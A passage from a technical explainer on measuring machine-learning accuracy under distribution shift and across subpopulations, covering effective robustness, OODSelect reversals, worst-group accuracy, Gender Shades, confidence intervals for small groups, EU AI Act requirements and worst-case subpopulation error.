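(α/γ) · (θ·μ/σ) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ).

The first term is a fixed multiple of the old probit accuracy, which gives the line. The second term differs between models, but it is small because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to θ. The size of θ·Δ is typically around 1/√d, or 0.01 with 10,000 features, so every model lies near the same line.

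The theorem applies only if the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the models have learned. When a spurious cue reverses, the data change along a feature the models use, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a line. Noise can also break the line by changing the shape of the data clouds. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise with the same pattern of variation as CIFAR-10 images, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

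### Effective robustness

Developers can't work out how much accuracy they will lose from a stable ranking alone. They need a and b, and estimating those requires labelled data from the new source. They also can't choose a model by the size of its drop, as the results on corrupted images showed. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls further, from 90% to 76%, but remains more accurate.

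Taori and colleagues wanted to separate robustness from being accurate in general. Write L(x) for the new accuracy that standard models typically reach when their familiar accuracy is x. A model's effective robustness is its distance above or below that baseline:

ρ(f) = Acc_new(f) − L(Acc_familiar(f)).

With the invented line above, L is 63.4% for the first model and 78.3% for the second, so their effective robustness is +11.6 and −2.3 points. The second model is still the better choice for the new data because its accuracy there is one point higher.

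Among 204 ImageNet models, Taori and colleagues found that most techniques meant to improve robustness gave no effective robustness on new photographs. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which sometimes added a point or two. They also scored models on the worst of several neighbouring video frames. On one such test, models trained to resist tiny changes to an image had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But for one standard design, this training lowered accuracy on the same test by 8.5 points on average. It had also made the models less accurate in general, which lowered the baseline accuracy expected of them on the test by even more.

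Effective robustness on one new dataset may also fail to carry over to another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained language models for natural language inference and tested them repeatedly during training on seven shifted sets, including HANS. For each set, they predicted the model's accuracy from its accuracy on familiar data at the same point in training, then subtracted the prediction from its actual accuracy. This difference is effective robustness with the model's own training history as the baseline. They then correlated the differences across pairs of sets. Some correlations were positive and others negative, and the correlation for the same pair could be positive in one model and negative in another.

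These results don't contradict the line, because Boglioni and colleagues removed the part of performance that accuracy on familiar data predicts. They also tested only one task, with at most 128 training examples per model. But a developer whose model beats the line on one shifted set shouldn't expect it to beat the line on another.

### Searching for cases where the line reverses

Even when accuracy on familiar data linearly predicts accuracy on new data, both are averages over many different cases. Model A beat Model B on average but did far worse on the rare accent. Similarly, the models with the best averages may tend to do worse on some new cases.

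Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such cases with a method they call OODSelect. In their main example, models decide whether a chest X-ray shows anything abnormal. The method has four steps:

1. Train many models on familiar data and measure their accuracy on held-out data from the same source. For the X-rays, Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 models of various designs on four datasets.
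2. Run every model on the new data, here 71,433 X-rays from a fifth dataset. Record the answers in a table with a row for each model and a column for each X-ray, writing 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
3. Fix a subset size S and search for the S columns on which accuracy has the most negative correlation with familiar accuracy. There are far too many subsets to try them all, so the method gives each X-ray a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1. It then adjusts the weights gradually to minimise corr(familiar accuracy, weighted new accuracy) + λ(S − Σsⱼ)², where the second term keeps the total weight close to S.
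4. Measure the correlation on models that played no part in the search. Salaudeen and colleagues searched with 60% of their models, used 20% to choose the best version of the search, and reported results for the last 20%.

The correlation was 0.86 over all the new X-rays. On a selected subset of 55,000 X-rays (77% of the total), it was −0.60, although the paper's fuller results give −0.46 for a subset of the same size. In Terra Incognita, a collection of wildlife photographs, the correlation was 0.89 over all 6,122 images from a new location and −0.77 on a selected 1,000 of them.

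Salaudeen and colleagues compared these subsets with two others of equal size. At 40,000 X-rays, the correlation was −0.97 for the selected subset, 0.84 for a random one and 0.64 for the X-rays that the most models got wrong, so the search did more than collect hard cases. The difference is less clear at other sizes, since the 7,500 hardest X-rays had a correlation of −0.44. The correlation was zero for the very hardest cases, probably because almost no model got any of them right, so accuracy barely varied between models.

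Whether one dev set is enough depends on the *ranking* of models, so the rank correlation matters more here than the ordinary one, which a few unusual models can dominate. The fuller results include both:

| New data | Selected cases | Correlation, all cases | Correlation, selected | Rank correlation, all cases | Rank correlation, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 40,000 of 71,433 | 0.85 | −0.97 | 0.84 | −0.98 |
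| Chest X-rays | 55,000 of 71,433 | 0.85 | −0.46 | 0.84 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 25,000 of 52,823 | 0.98 | −0.96 | 0.90 | −0.73 |
| Tumour images, one hospital | 60,000 of 146,722 | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.48 | +0.28 |
| Wildlife photographs | 1,000 of 6,122 | 0.89 | −0.77 | 0.60 | −0.22 |
| Sketches of objects | 250 of 3,929 | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.67 | +0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that using rank correlation leaves their findings unchanged. That is true for the X-rays and the comments, and fair for the wildlife photographs, where a larger subset of 1,500 has a rank correlation of −0.54. But on the selected sketches and these tumour images, models that were more accurate on familiar data still tended to rank higher on new data.

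### Testing the OODSelect result

Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subsets to show the effect. A search that can pick any 55,000 of 71,433 X-rays could produce a negative correlation just by exploiting chance errors in the models it uses, but those errors wouldn't recur in the held-out models. If better models were more likely to be right on every X-ray, the held-out models should show a positive correlation on any subset. Their correlation was negative, so better models must be wrong more often on some X-rays. When Salaudeen and colleagues searched with some families of model designs and tested on others, the correlation for the X-rays weakened but stayed negative.

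However, they held out models, not X-rays. New patients at the same hospital would presumably include similar cases, but nobody can yet identify them. To act on the result, a hospital would need a rule for recognising these cases that had been tested on X-rays the search hadn't used.

A subset's effect on overall accuracy depends on both its size and how much accuracy changes within it. Suppose a model that is more accurate on familiar data is 20 points worse than a second model on 10,000 new X-rays and 4 points better on another 45,000. It gets 2,000 fewer right in the first group and 1,800 more in the second, so it is slightly worse on the 55,000 together, even though it does better on the larger group. A correlation near −1 means that accuracy on a subset falls consistently as familiar accuracy rises, but the fall may be only a fraction of a point.

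A reversal can also occur without a spurious cue. *Deconstructing Distributions* (Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) describes a photograph labelled "Dalmatian" that also contains a football. Only the better models detect the ball, which draws them away from the expected answer. Wrong or ambiguous labels explain some reversals of this kind but not all, because Kaplun and colleagues also assembled 1,000 images with few labelling errors on which accuracy fell by nearly 20 points for a 20-point gain on CIFAR-10. The comparison with the hardest X-rays doesn't rule out labelling errors, because a good model is more likely than a poor one to contradict a wrong label.

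The selected X-rays do have some features in common. One category of pleural conditions, which affect the lining around the lungs, has a prevalence of 68% in the subset and 61% in the full set, and the mix of sexes and races differs too. Salaudeen and colleagues report that models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest cavity. The difference in prevalence is only indirect evidence for this, and comparing the models on *all* patients with pleural conditions, including those the search left out, would be more convincing. The seven-point difference shows that the subset isn't random, but it doesn't identify a group that a doctor would recognise.

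The reversal also depends on how the models were trained. Salaudeen and colleagues tested general-purpose models that handle both images and text, without training them on the familiar X-rays. These models' accuracy on the selected X-rays had a correlation of 0.94 with their accuracy on the familiar ones. The researchers warn against taking this as evidence of robustness, since both sets may be equally new to the models, or the models may have seen both before.

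An MIT News article by Jarvis (2026), *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, also gives a stronger version of the result. It quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". Those percentages match the sizes of the largest subsets where accuracy has a correlation of about −0.3 or below with accuracy on familiar data. But a correlation of −0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation between models, and even a strong negative correlation doesn't guarantee that the best model on familiar data is the worst on the subset. For example, if five models have accuracies of 90%, 88%, 86%, 84% and 82% on familiar data and 62%, 60%, 64%, 66% and 68% on a subset, the correlation is −0.9, but the second-best model on familiar data is the worst on the subset.

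A hospital that wants the highest average accuracy on its X-rays can rely on the linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data, since the correlation over the full set is about 0.85. But the model it picks this way may not be the best one for each kind of patient.

### Reversals without selecting cases

Even average accuracy over a whole shifted dataset can fall as accuracy on familiar data rises. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks trained on the WILDS tumour images and retrained only the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly all the networks, longer retraining raised accuracy at familiar hospitals slightly and lowered it at the new one. The pattern was clearer when they used a method that pushes models to rely on different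 features, which gave a wider range of accuracies. They also found inverse correlations of varying strength on four of five other datasets.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this trade-off because of the models they compared. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models with ten passes of retraining and plotted all ten networks together, the downward trends disappeared. Almost every model now had the same accuracy on familiar data, while accuracy on new data varied widely for no visible reason. Researchers who keep only the models with the highest accuracy on familiar data create the same problem, because they discard the models that could reveal a trade-off.

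Teney and colleagues attribute the trade-off to spurious cues. They suggest that under mild shifts, such as a rebuilt test set, accuracy on new data usually rises with accuracy on familiar data, while larger shifts make more cues unreliable and can flatten or reverse this trend. They can't estimate how often reversals happen, and some of their models came from a method that few developers would use. But their results are a good reason not to rely on accuracy on familiar data alone when deciding when to stop training or which version of a model to use, if a large shift is likely.

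### When the source of the data predicts the label

In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether developers can avoid the problem by replacing average accuracy with worst-group accuracy, still measured on familiar data. They tested this under *provenance shift*, in which the link between a record's source and its label changes. For example, a clinic may first collect notes mainly from patients with suspected drug problems, then start including all patients. A model that has learned to recognise the clinic's style of writing will then predict drug problems too often.

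Tan and colleagues trained text classifiers on data from two sources, with the positive label about four times as common in one as in the other (80% and 20% in their balanced design). For the shifted test, they reversed the two rates but kept the overall share of positive labels the same. A classifier that used only the source to predict the label would fall from 80% accuracy to 20%.

Across five training runs on each of three datasets, worst-group accuracy on familiar data did not reliably predict worst-group accuracy after the shift. With only five runs per dataset, however, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and repeated runs of one design may vary too little to reveal a linear relationship. The results therefore give developers no support for relying on the familiar score, but they don't rule out a relationship between the two scores.

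The size of the shift was a much better predictor. Tan and colleagues varied the ratio between the two sources' rates in steps, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale accounted for 86% to 97% of the variation in shifted worst-group accuracy, depending on the dataset. A developer could run this kind of simulation before release and use the line to estimate accuracy as the ratio changes. But working out the current ratio requires labels from each source, so this method also needs some labelled new data.

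## Accuracy on named subpopulations

A hospital that knows which subpopulations of patients it is worried about can measure a model's accuracy on each group separately. This requires a list of the groups and a record of which test cases belong to each. It often requires no new data, because the test set already includes patients from these groups.

### Worst-group accuracy, the gap and adjusted accuracy

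Suppose the list has K groups. A model's accuracy on group g is its share of right answers among the cases in that group:

Acc_g(f) = Pr[f(x) = y, given that the case belongs to g].

Evaluators summarise the K accuracies in several ways. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of them. The gap is the highest minus the lowest. Adjusted accuracy is their plain average, (1/K) Σ Acc_g, which gives each group equal weight however many cases it has (some papers use the same name for averages with other weights). Here are the results for the command recognisers A and B, along with a third model that is right on 66% of both accents:

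| | Average | Worst-group | Gap | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 93% | 66% | 30 points | 81% |
| Model B | 92% | 92% | 0 | 92% |
| Third model | 66% | 66% | 0 | 66% |

The gap is a poor measure on its own because it doesn't distinguish B from the third model, and A's developers could shrink it by making A worse for the common accent. *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022) avoids these problems by comparing models on overall accuracy, worst-group accuracy and the gap.

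A model's accuracy on a mixture of groups is a weighted average of its accuracies on each group, so it can't be lower than its accuracy on the worst group. Worst-group accuracy is therefore a lower bound that holds however the proportions of the groups change. But this assumes that the distribution of examples within each group stays the same. If older patients at a new hospital have different illnesses from the older patients in the test set, accuracy can fall below the bound.

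### Groups defined by attribute and label

Evaluators can define groups by an attribute alone, such as accent, or by both an attribute and the correct label. The choice matters most when one label is rare. Suppose 2% of chatbot replies in each language are harmful, and a classifier labels every reply harmless. Its accuracy is 98% in every group if we group the replies by language, but 0% in every group of harmful replies if we group them by language and label.

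The best-known test with groups of the second kind is Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). The model has to tell waterbirds from land birds, but waterbirds nearly always appear over water in the training images, so a model can do well by using the background. Waterbirds measures accuracy on four groups, one for each combination of bird and background. A model that relies on the background will have low accuracy on waterbirds over land and land birds over water. Grouping by background alone would partly hide these errors. If 95 of 100 birds pictured on land are land birds, a model that uses only the background is 95% accurate on the land group.

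Sagawa and colleagues also proposed a training method, group DRO, which tries to minimise the model's loss (a penalty for wrong or unsure answers) on whichever group has the highest loss. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) quote published worst-group accuracies of 72.6% for standard training and 91.4% for group DRO. When they retrained only the last layer of a network, they got 51.0% and 65.4% respectively. This is not a failed replication, because they started from a deliberately simple network and used a different mix of test images. However, it shows that 91.4% is a result for the whole training procedure, and a developer who uses only part of it may get much lower accuracy.

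The minimum accuracy over groups defined by attribute and label can also rise after a change that helps nobody much. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, used Google's language model Gemma 3 12B to detect toxic online comments. They divided the comments into 16 groups by which of eight identities each one mentioned and whether it was toxic. Accuracy was lowest, at 53.0%, on non-toxic comments that mention Black people. One rewritten instruction raised accuracy on this group by 22 points, mostly by making the model less likely to label any comment toxic. Its accuracy on toxic comments that mention Black people fell from 82.4% to 60.8%.

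Marchenko and Somov instead calculate balanced accuracy for each identity, which is the average of the accuracies on toxic and non-toxic comments, and take the lowest. For comments that mention Black people, balanced accuracy barely changed, from 67.7% to 67.9%. This score is better if both kinds of error are equally harmful. If the main concern is wrongly deleting harmless comments, accuracy on each of the 16 groups is more informative.

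### Gender Shades and a more recent test

The study that did most to make group accuracy familiar outside research is probably *Gender Shades*. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist classified each person's skin type. In April and May 2017, the systems made these errors:

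| System | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

There were about 270 darker-skinned women, so the margin of error on IBM's 34.7% error rate is about 6 points, far too small to explain the difference. Splitting by gender alone or by skin type alone would have made the problem look smaller, because IBM's error rate was 20.3% for all women and 22.4% for all darker-skinned people.

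Older test sets would have hidden much of this error. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new set but only 4.4% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark in which 59.4% of the people were lighter-skinned men. If we apply IBM's four error rates to IJB-A's mix of groups, the overall error falls from 12.1% to about 5.1%.

Buolamwini and Gebru also considered whether the African portraits were simply worse photographs. They repeated the analysis on the South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and poses and included both lighter- and darker-skinned people. The error rates for darker-skinned women were still between 23.8% and 36.0%, while no other group exceeded 5.7%. This makes photo quality an unlikely explanation, although skin type may correlate with face shape or styles of hair and dress that were rare in the training data. The study tested guesses about gender, so it didn't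 measure how often these companies' products confused one person with another.

Large gaps also occur in newer, general-purpose models. Marchenko and Somov gave Gemma about 500 comments in each of six languages. Its balanced accuracy at detecting toxicity was 97.2% in Russian, 92.1% in English and 72.1% in Amharic, where it missed 40% of the toxic comments. The comments differ between languages, so some sets may be harder or have worse labels. Two models from other developers, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B, did worse on largely the same languages as Gemma. That could be because of the comments or labels, or because all three models learned from little Amharic text.

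### Small groups and the bias of the minimum

Dividing a test set into groups leaves fewer cases in each. For a group with 50 cases and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/50), or 4.2 points, so the 95% margin of error is about 8 points. To reduce the margin to 3 points, we need 0.09 × (1.96/0.03)² ≈ 385 cases, or 7,700 for twenty such groups.

Taking the minimum across groups makes sampling error worse, because it favors groups with unlucky samples. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% on each of 20 groups, and we test it on 50 cases from each. The lowest of 20 equally noisy scores is typically about 1.87 standard errors below the true accuracy, which gives roughly 82%. An exact calculation gives 81.5%. There is also a 39% chance that at least one group scores 80% or less, so an evaluator could easily report a ten-point failure that doesn't exist. With 385 cases per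 group, the expected minimum rises to about 87%, which is still three points too low.

Octadion and colleagues saw the same bias when they measured how often a model's set of possible labels for an image contained the right one. The rate for the lowest of four groups was 1.8 to 4.5 points below the four-group average, about the gap that chance would produce if the groups were equal.

The bias shrinks when one group is clearly worse than the others. Marchenko and Somov tested this by resampling. They drew 4,000 new test sets at random from their original cases, allowing repeats, and checked each time which group had the lowest balanced accuracy. They did this for each of the 20 to 36 instructions they were comparing and for the original one. These are the results for a typical instruction:

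| Test | Groups | Same group stays worst | Bias of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 8 identities | 47% | −1.3 points |
| Contradictions between sentences (MultiNLI) | 10 genres | 91% | −0.1 points |
| Toxic comments in several languages | 6 languages | 93% | −0.1 points |

Every group in a test had the same number of cases, so the instability on CivilComments didn't come from one tiny group. Several identities were about equally hard, and which one ranked last depended on small chance differences. A developer who collected more data for the "worst" identity might well have picked the wrong one.

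Patient groups may be even harder to rank. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) compared two models that predict deaths in intensive care, and ranked 158 groups of patients by how much the models' performance differed and how often patients died. The rank correlation with a similar ranking on a separate half of the held-out patients was 0.032, so the two rankings were practically unrelated. However, the second ranking left out the death rate, which probably lowered the correlation, and neither ranking was based on the accuracy of a single model. The result is a reason to repeat any ranking of groups on new data, but it doesn't show how unstable a ranking by accuracy would be.

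The minimum also makes it harder to tell whether a model has improved. On CivilComments, the best of 36 new instructions raised the lowest balanced accuracy by 1.9 points. Marchenko and Somov calculated that the best of 36 would gain 2.7 points on average by luck if none was better than the original.

The minimum score across subpopulations can also hide an improvement on one of them. In the test with six languages, one instruction raised balanced accuracy on Amharic by 6.1 points, from 72.1% to 78.2%. But German fell from 77.7% to 74.5% and became the new minimum, so the minimum rose by only 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Anyone who cares about Amharic speakers needs to see the Amharic score as well as the minimum. The improvement occurred with only one model, and the same instruction didn't help on Amharic with GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-235B.

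### Intervals, minimum sizes and pooling

The simplest remedy is to print an interval next to every group's score. The usual formula fails when a small group has no errors, so evaluators often use the Wilson interval instead. For an observed accuracy a on n cases, with z = 1.96, its ends are

[a + z²/2n ± z√(a(1 − a)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

If a model gets 45 out of 50 answers right, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from 78.6% to 95.7%. In *Gender Shades*, Microsoft's system made no errors on about 27 lighter-skinned South African women, but the Wilson interval for its error rate still reaches 12%.

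Confidence intervals for individual groups don't account for how many groups are tested. If we test 20 equally accurate groups separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each group with all the patients outside it and applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 20 groups of 50 cases each, this widens the margin of error from about 8 points to nearly 13, which reduces false alarms but causes the evaluator to miss more real failures.

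Another option is to leave out very small groups. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for this kind of analysis, lets the user set a minimum group size and limit how many attributes to combine. Groups quickly become too small as attributes are combined. Adu Bonsu found enough patients to detect a meaningful difference in 75% of groups defined by one attribute, 31% of those defined by two, and none of those defined by three. A minimum size prevents unreliable estimates, but it also removes the patients the developers know least about. It seems better to list these groups as untested than to drop them from the report.

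Pooling keeps small groups but borrows information from the rest. A simple version moves each group's accuracy a_g towards the overall accuracy a:

pooled estimate = w · a_g + (1 − w) · a, where w = τ²/(τ² + s²).

Here s is the standard error of the group's score and τ is the typical size of the true differences between groups. Suppose overall accuracy is 90%, τ is 3 points and a group of 50 cases scores 80%. Then s is 4.2 points and w is about one third, so the pooled estimate is 86.7%. If the group had 500 cases, w would be 0.83 and the estimate would be 81.7%, closer to the group's own score because the larger sample is stronger evidence.

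Evaluators can also pool cases by using a regression on all of them to predict from age, sex, hospital and so on whether the model will be right. The estimate for a group of 12 elderly women at one hospital then also draws on results for other elderly patients, other women and other patients at that hospital. This estimate can be misleading if the model does especially badly on that combination. In *Gender Shades*, IBM's error rate was 0.3% for lighter-skinned men, 7.1% for lighter-skinned women and 12.0% for darker-skinned men. Adding the separate effects of gender and skin type predicts an error rate of 18.8% for darker-skinned women, but the actual rate was 34.7%.

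Marchenko and Somov also object to smoothing the minimum. On CivilComments, only 60% of the differences between instructions that they found using the minimum on one half of the test also appeared on the other half. With a smoothed minimum, which gives every group some weight, the share was 87% to 89%. But the smoothed score ranked the instructions almost exactly as the plain average over groups did, so it was more stable because it no longer measured the worst group. Collecting more cases from the small groups is expensive, but it's the only remedy that adds information about them.

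### What a gap means

Even when we have enough data and the accuracy gap between groups is real, developers may not be able to fix it, because some groups' outcomes are harder to predict. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), 0.6% of hospital patients aged 30 to 44 died during their stay, compared with 4.1% of those aged 75 to 89. A model that predicts survival for everybody would be 99.4% accurate on the younger group and 95.9% on the older one, a gap of 3.5 points, even though it treats all patients the same way.

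For this reason Pfohl and colleagues also used the AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. The AUC doesn't depend directly on how many patients die. Their model's AUC was 0.89 for patients aged 30 to 44 and 0.73 for the oldest group, so deaths really were harder for it to predict in the oldest group.

They then tried to help the worse-off groups by training a separate model for each group, balancing the training data, choosing models by their performance on the worst group, and using several versions of group DRO. These methods rarely did better than standard training. Gardner and colleagues found similar results on eight datasets about people, covering subjects such as income and credit, where ordinary models built from decision trees matched or beat the specialised methods on worst-group accuracy.

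These results probably differ from the large gain on Waterbirds because the models fail for different reasons. The Waterbirds photographs show the bird clearly, so a model that stops relying on the background can use the bird instead. Hospital records may not contain the information needed to predict an 85-year-old's death. Pfohl and colleagues suggest collecting more data from the group or finding less noisy measurements.

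Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) generalize the argument in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. Even an ideal model that gives the true probability of the outcome for each person will usually score differently on different groups, because some groups contain more people whose outcomes are uncertain. Developers could then equalize accuracy only by making the model worse for somebody.

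Their suggestion is to compare each group with a reweighted version of the whole population. Choose a variable V that might explain the gap, such as the severity of the illness. Let Acc(v) be the model's accuracy on everyone with V = v, and let P(v | g) be the share of group g with that value. The part of the group's score that V doesn't explain is

T_g = Acc_g − Σ Acc(v) · P(v | g), summed over all values v.

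Suppose a model is right on 95% of mild cases and 75% of severe ones, whatever the patient's age. If 80% of all patients have mild cases, overall accuracy is 91%. If only 40% of older patients have mild cases, accuracy on them is 83%. The raw difference is eight points, but if we reweight the full population to 40% mild cases, accuracy on it is also 83%, so T_g is zero. The model is less accurate on older patients only because a larger share of them have severe cases.

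This doesn't show that the gap is acceptable. T_g would still be zero if the model saw few severe cases in training and could have reached 85% on them with more data. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues point out this limit and recommend using the method alongside ordinary group scores. The method also doesn't help if the labels are systematically wrong. If doctors have often missed a disease in women, a model that copies their diagnoses can be equally accurate for both sexes when measured against those diagnoses, while missing the disease in women.

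They also applied the method to US census data. The model's inputs explained much of the difference in scores between racial and ethnic groups when it predicted whether a person earned over $50,000, but much less when it predicted who had public health insurance. In the insurance task, adding race or ethnicity as an input improved predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that the same inputs were associated with different outcomes in different groups.

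A smaller gap between groups may not be a good sign either. *FOCUS* (Restrepo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared models that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. Models with a higher AUC tended to have larger differences between age groups in how often they caught the disease or raised a false alarm. Part of the reason may be that a weak model that gives nearly everyone the same answer has almost no gap to measure.

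Still, the raw gap is the right measure for deciding whether to rely on a model for a group. An 80-year-old patient wants to know how often the model is right about patients like her, and explaining why it is often wrong doesn't make its advice safer. A hospital can act on that number by asking doctors to review the model's predictions for older patients or by ordering another test. The test may also make the outcome more predictable, since "unpredictable" here means unpredictable from the inputs the model already has. The adjusted gap helps when deciding how to improve the model.

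### Missing group labels and privacy

All of this requires knowing which group each person belongs to, and many datasets don't record that. Restrepo and colleagues assembled ten public collections of retinal photographs but could compare age and sex groups on only three. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) adds that the relevant groups can change. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, vaccination and earlier infection created distinctions between patients that no dataset from early 2020 could have included.

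Developers sometimes guess the missing labels, for instance by using another model to detect a speaker's accent. Even fairly accurate guesses can hide a failure. Suppose 10% of Model A's speakers have the rare accent, and the accent detector mislabels 10% of each group. Out of 1,000 speakers, it labels 90 of the 100 rare-accent speakers correctly but also puts 90 of the 900 others in the rare group. Half the speakers in that group don't have the rare accent, so A's measured accuracy on it is about 81% instead of 66%.

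Asking people directly is more reliable but raises privacy problems. EU data protection law generally prohibits organisations from processing data about ethnicity, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. The EU's AI Act adds a narrow exception for finding and correcting bias in high-risk systems, if other data isn't sufficient and the developer protects the information and later deletes it. Publishing scores for tiny groups can also expose individuals, which is another reason to set a minimum group size.

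### What the EU AI Act asks for

The AI Act requires the technical documentation for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to give both the system's overall expected accuracy and its accuracy for the specific people or groups it is meant for. The instructions for use must also describe performance on such groups "when appropriate". The Act demands an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no minimum for any group and no maximum gap between groups. A very low score for one group would therefore not break a numerical limit, although it might be evidence that the system fails other requirements.

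These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Developers need to check which dates apply to their systems.

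### Hidden stratification

A model can fail on a group that even complete records of age, sex and ethnicity don't identify. Gourabathina and colleagues describe medical imaging models that do well on a broad disease label but fail on rare, clinically important subtypes. Researchers call this hidden stratification because the label covers several strata, or subgroups, that nobody has recorded separately.

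For example, many X-rays labeled "collapsed lung" come from patients who already have a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment, and a model can learn to rely on the tube. Suppose 80 of 100 collapsed lungs have a drain, and the model detects 95% of those but only 50% of the rest. It finds 86 of the 100, and its results may be similar for men and women and for every age group, but the patients it misses most often are the ones who haven't been treated yet. Evaluators can measure "collapsed lung without a drain" like any other group, but only if someone thinks of drains and a radiologist marks them.

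## Worst-case accuracy over subpopulations that nobody has named

Collapsed lungs without a drain were missing from the hospital's list because nobody had recorded which patients had a drain. Even when all the relevant attributes are recorded, a list can miss groups because there are so many possible combinations. With ten yes-or-no attributes, if a group can require "yes", require "no" or ignore each attribute, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible groups. If the attributes are independent and evenly split, more than half of these groups would have fewer than 100 cases in a test set of 10,000.

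Checking each attribute separately can miss harm to people who share a combination of attributes. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and a classifier that accepts only the Black men and white women. It accepts half of each race and half of each gender, but rejects every Black woman. Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness*, compare this to *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, in which five Black women sued General Motors over its seniority system. The court did not let them sue specifically as Black women, and the judge worried that the number of protected groups would multiply.

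### The worst error at a given share

An evaluator who can't list the groups can set a minimum size and look for the worst group that is at least that large. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, define the metric this way. The evaluator chooses a share α and a set of attributes Z, such as age and region. Write μ(z) for the model's average error on cases with Z = z, and P_Z for the distribution of the attributes in the data. The worst-case subpopulation error is

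W_α = max E_Q[μ(Z)], over all Q with P_Z = aQ + (1 − a)Q′ for some a ≥ α and some Q′.

The condition means that Q describes at least a share α of the population, and Q′ describes the rest. A subpopulation may include only some of the 70-year-olds, but it can't be chosen to include just those the model got wrong, because every 70-year-old is assigned the average error for that age.

Taking the cases with the highest μ(z) until they make up a share α gives the maximum. Replacing any of them, or adding more, could only lower the average or leave it unchanged. So W_α is the average error of the worst α share, after error is averaged within each value of Z. In finance, this quantity is called conditional value at risk.

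Suppose Z divides the data into five equal cells with errors of 2%, 4%, 6%, 10% and 28%, so the average error is 10%.

| Minimum share α | Worst subpopulation | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | The 28% cell | 28% |
| 30% | The 28% cell and half of the 10% cell | 22% |
| 40% | The 28% and 10% cells | 19% |
| 100% | Everyone | 10% |

Below α = 20% the answer stays at 28%, because nothing in Z distinguishes one part of the worst cell from another.

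An equivalent formula is useful for estimation:

W_α = min over η of { η + E[(μ(Z) − η)₊]/α },

where (·)₊ replaces negative numbers with zero. The best η is the cutoff between the worst α share and the rest. At α = 30% the cutoff is 10%, and the formula gives 10 + (0.2 × 18)/0.3 = 22%, as in the table.

If it's hard to settle on a share, the evaluator can set an error limit instead and find the smallest α for which W_α stays within it. Li and colleagues call this threshold α* and treat it as a certificate of robustness. In the example, W_α = 10 + 3.6/α (in percent) for α between 20% and 40%, so a limit of 20% error gives an α* of 36%. Every subpopulation with at least 36% of the cases meets the limit, but some smaller ones don't. A lower α* is better because the guarantee covers smaller groups.

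### Estimating it from data

With five large cells, we could simply count the errors in each. But if Z includes exact age, income and location, almost every case has its own value of Z. We then see whether the model was right on that one case, not its average error on similar cases. Li and colleagues therefore estimate W_α in two stages:

1. On one part of the test data, train a second model, μ̂, to predict the first model's error from Z.
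2. On the other part, use μ̂ to flag the α share with the highest predicted error, and average those predictions.

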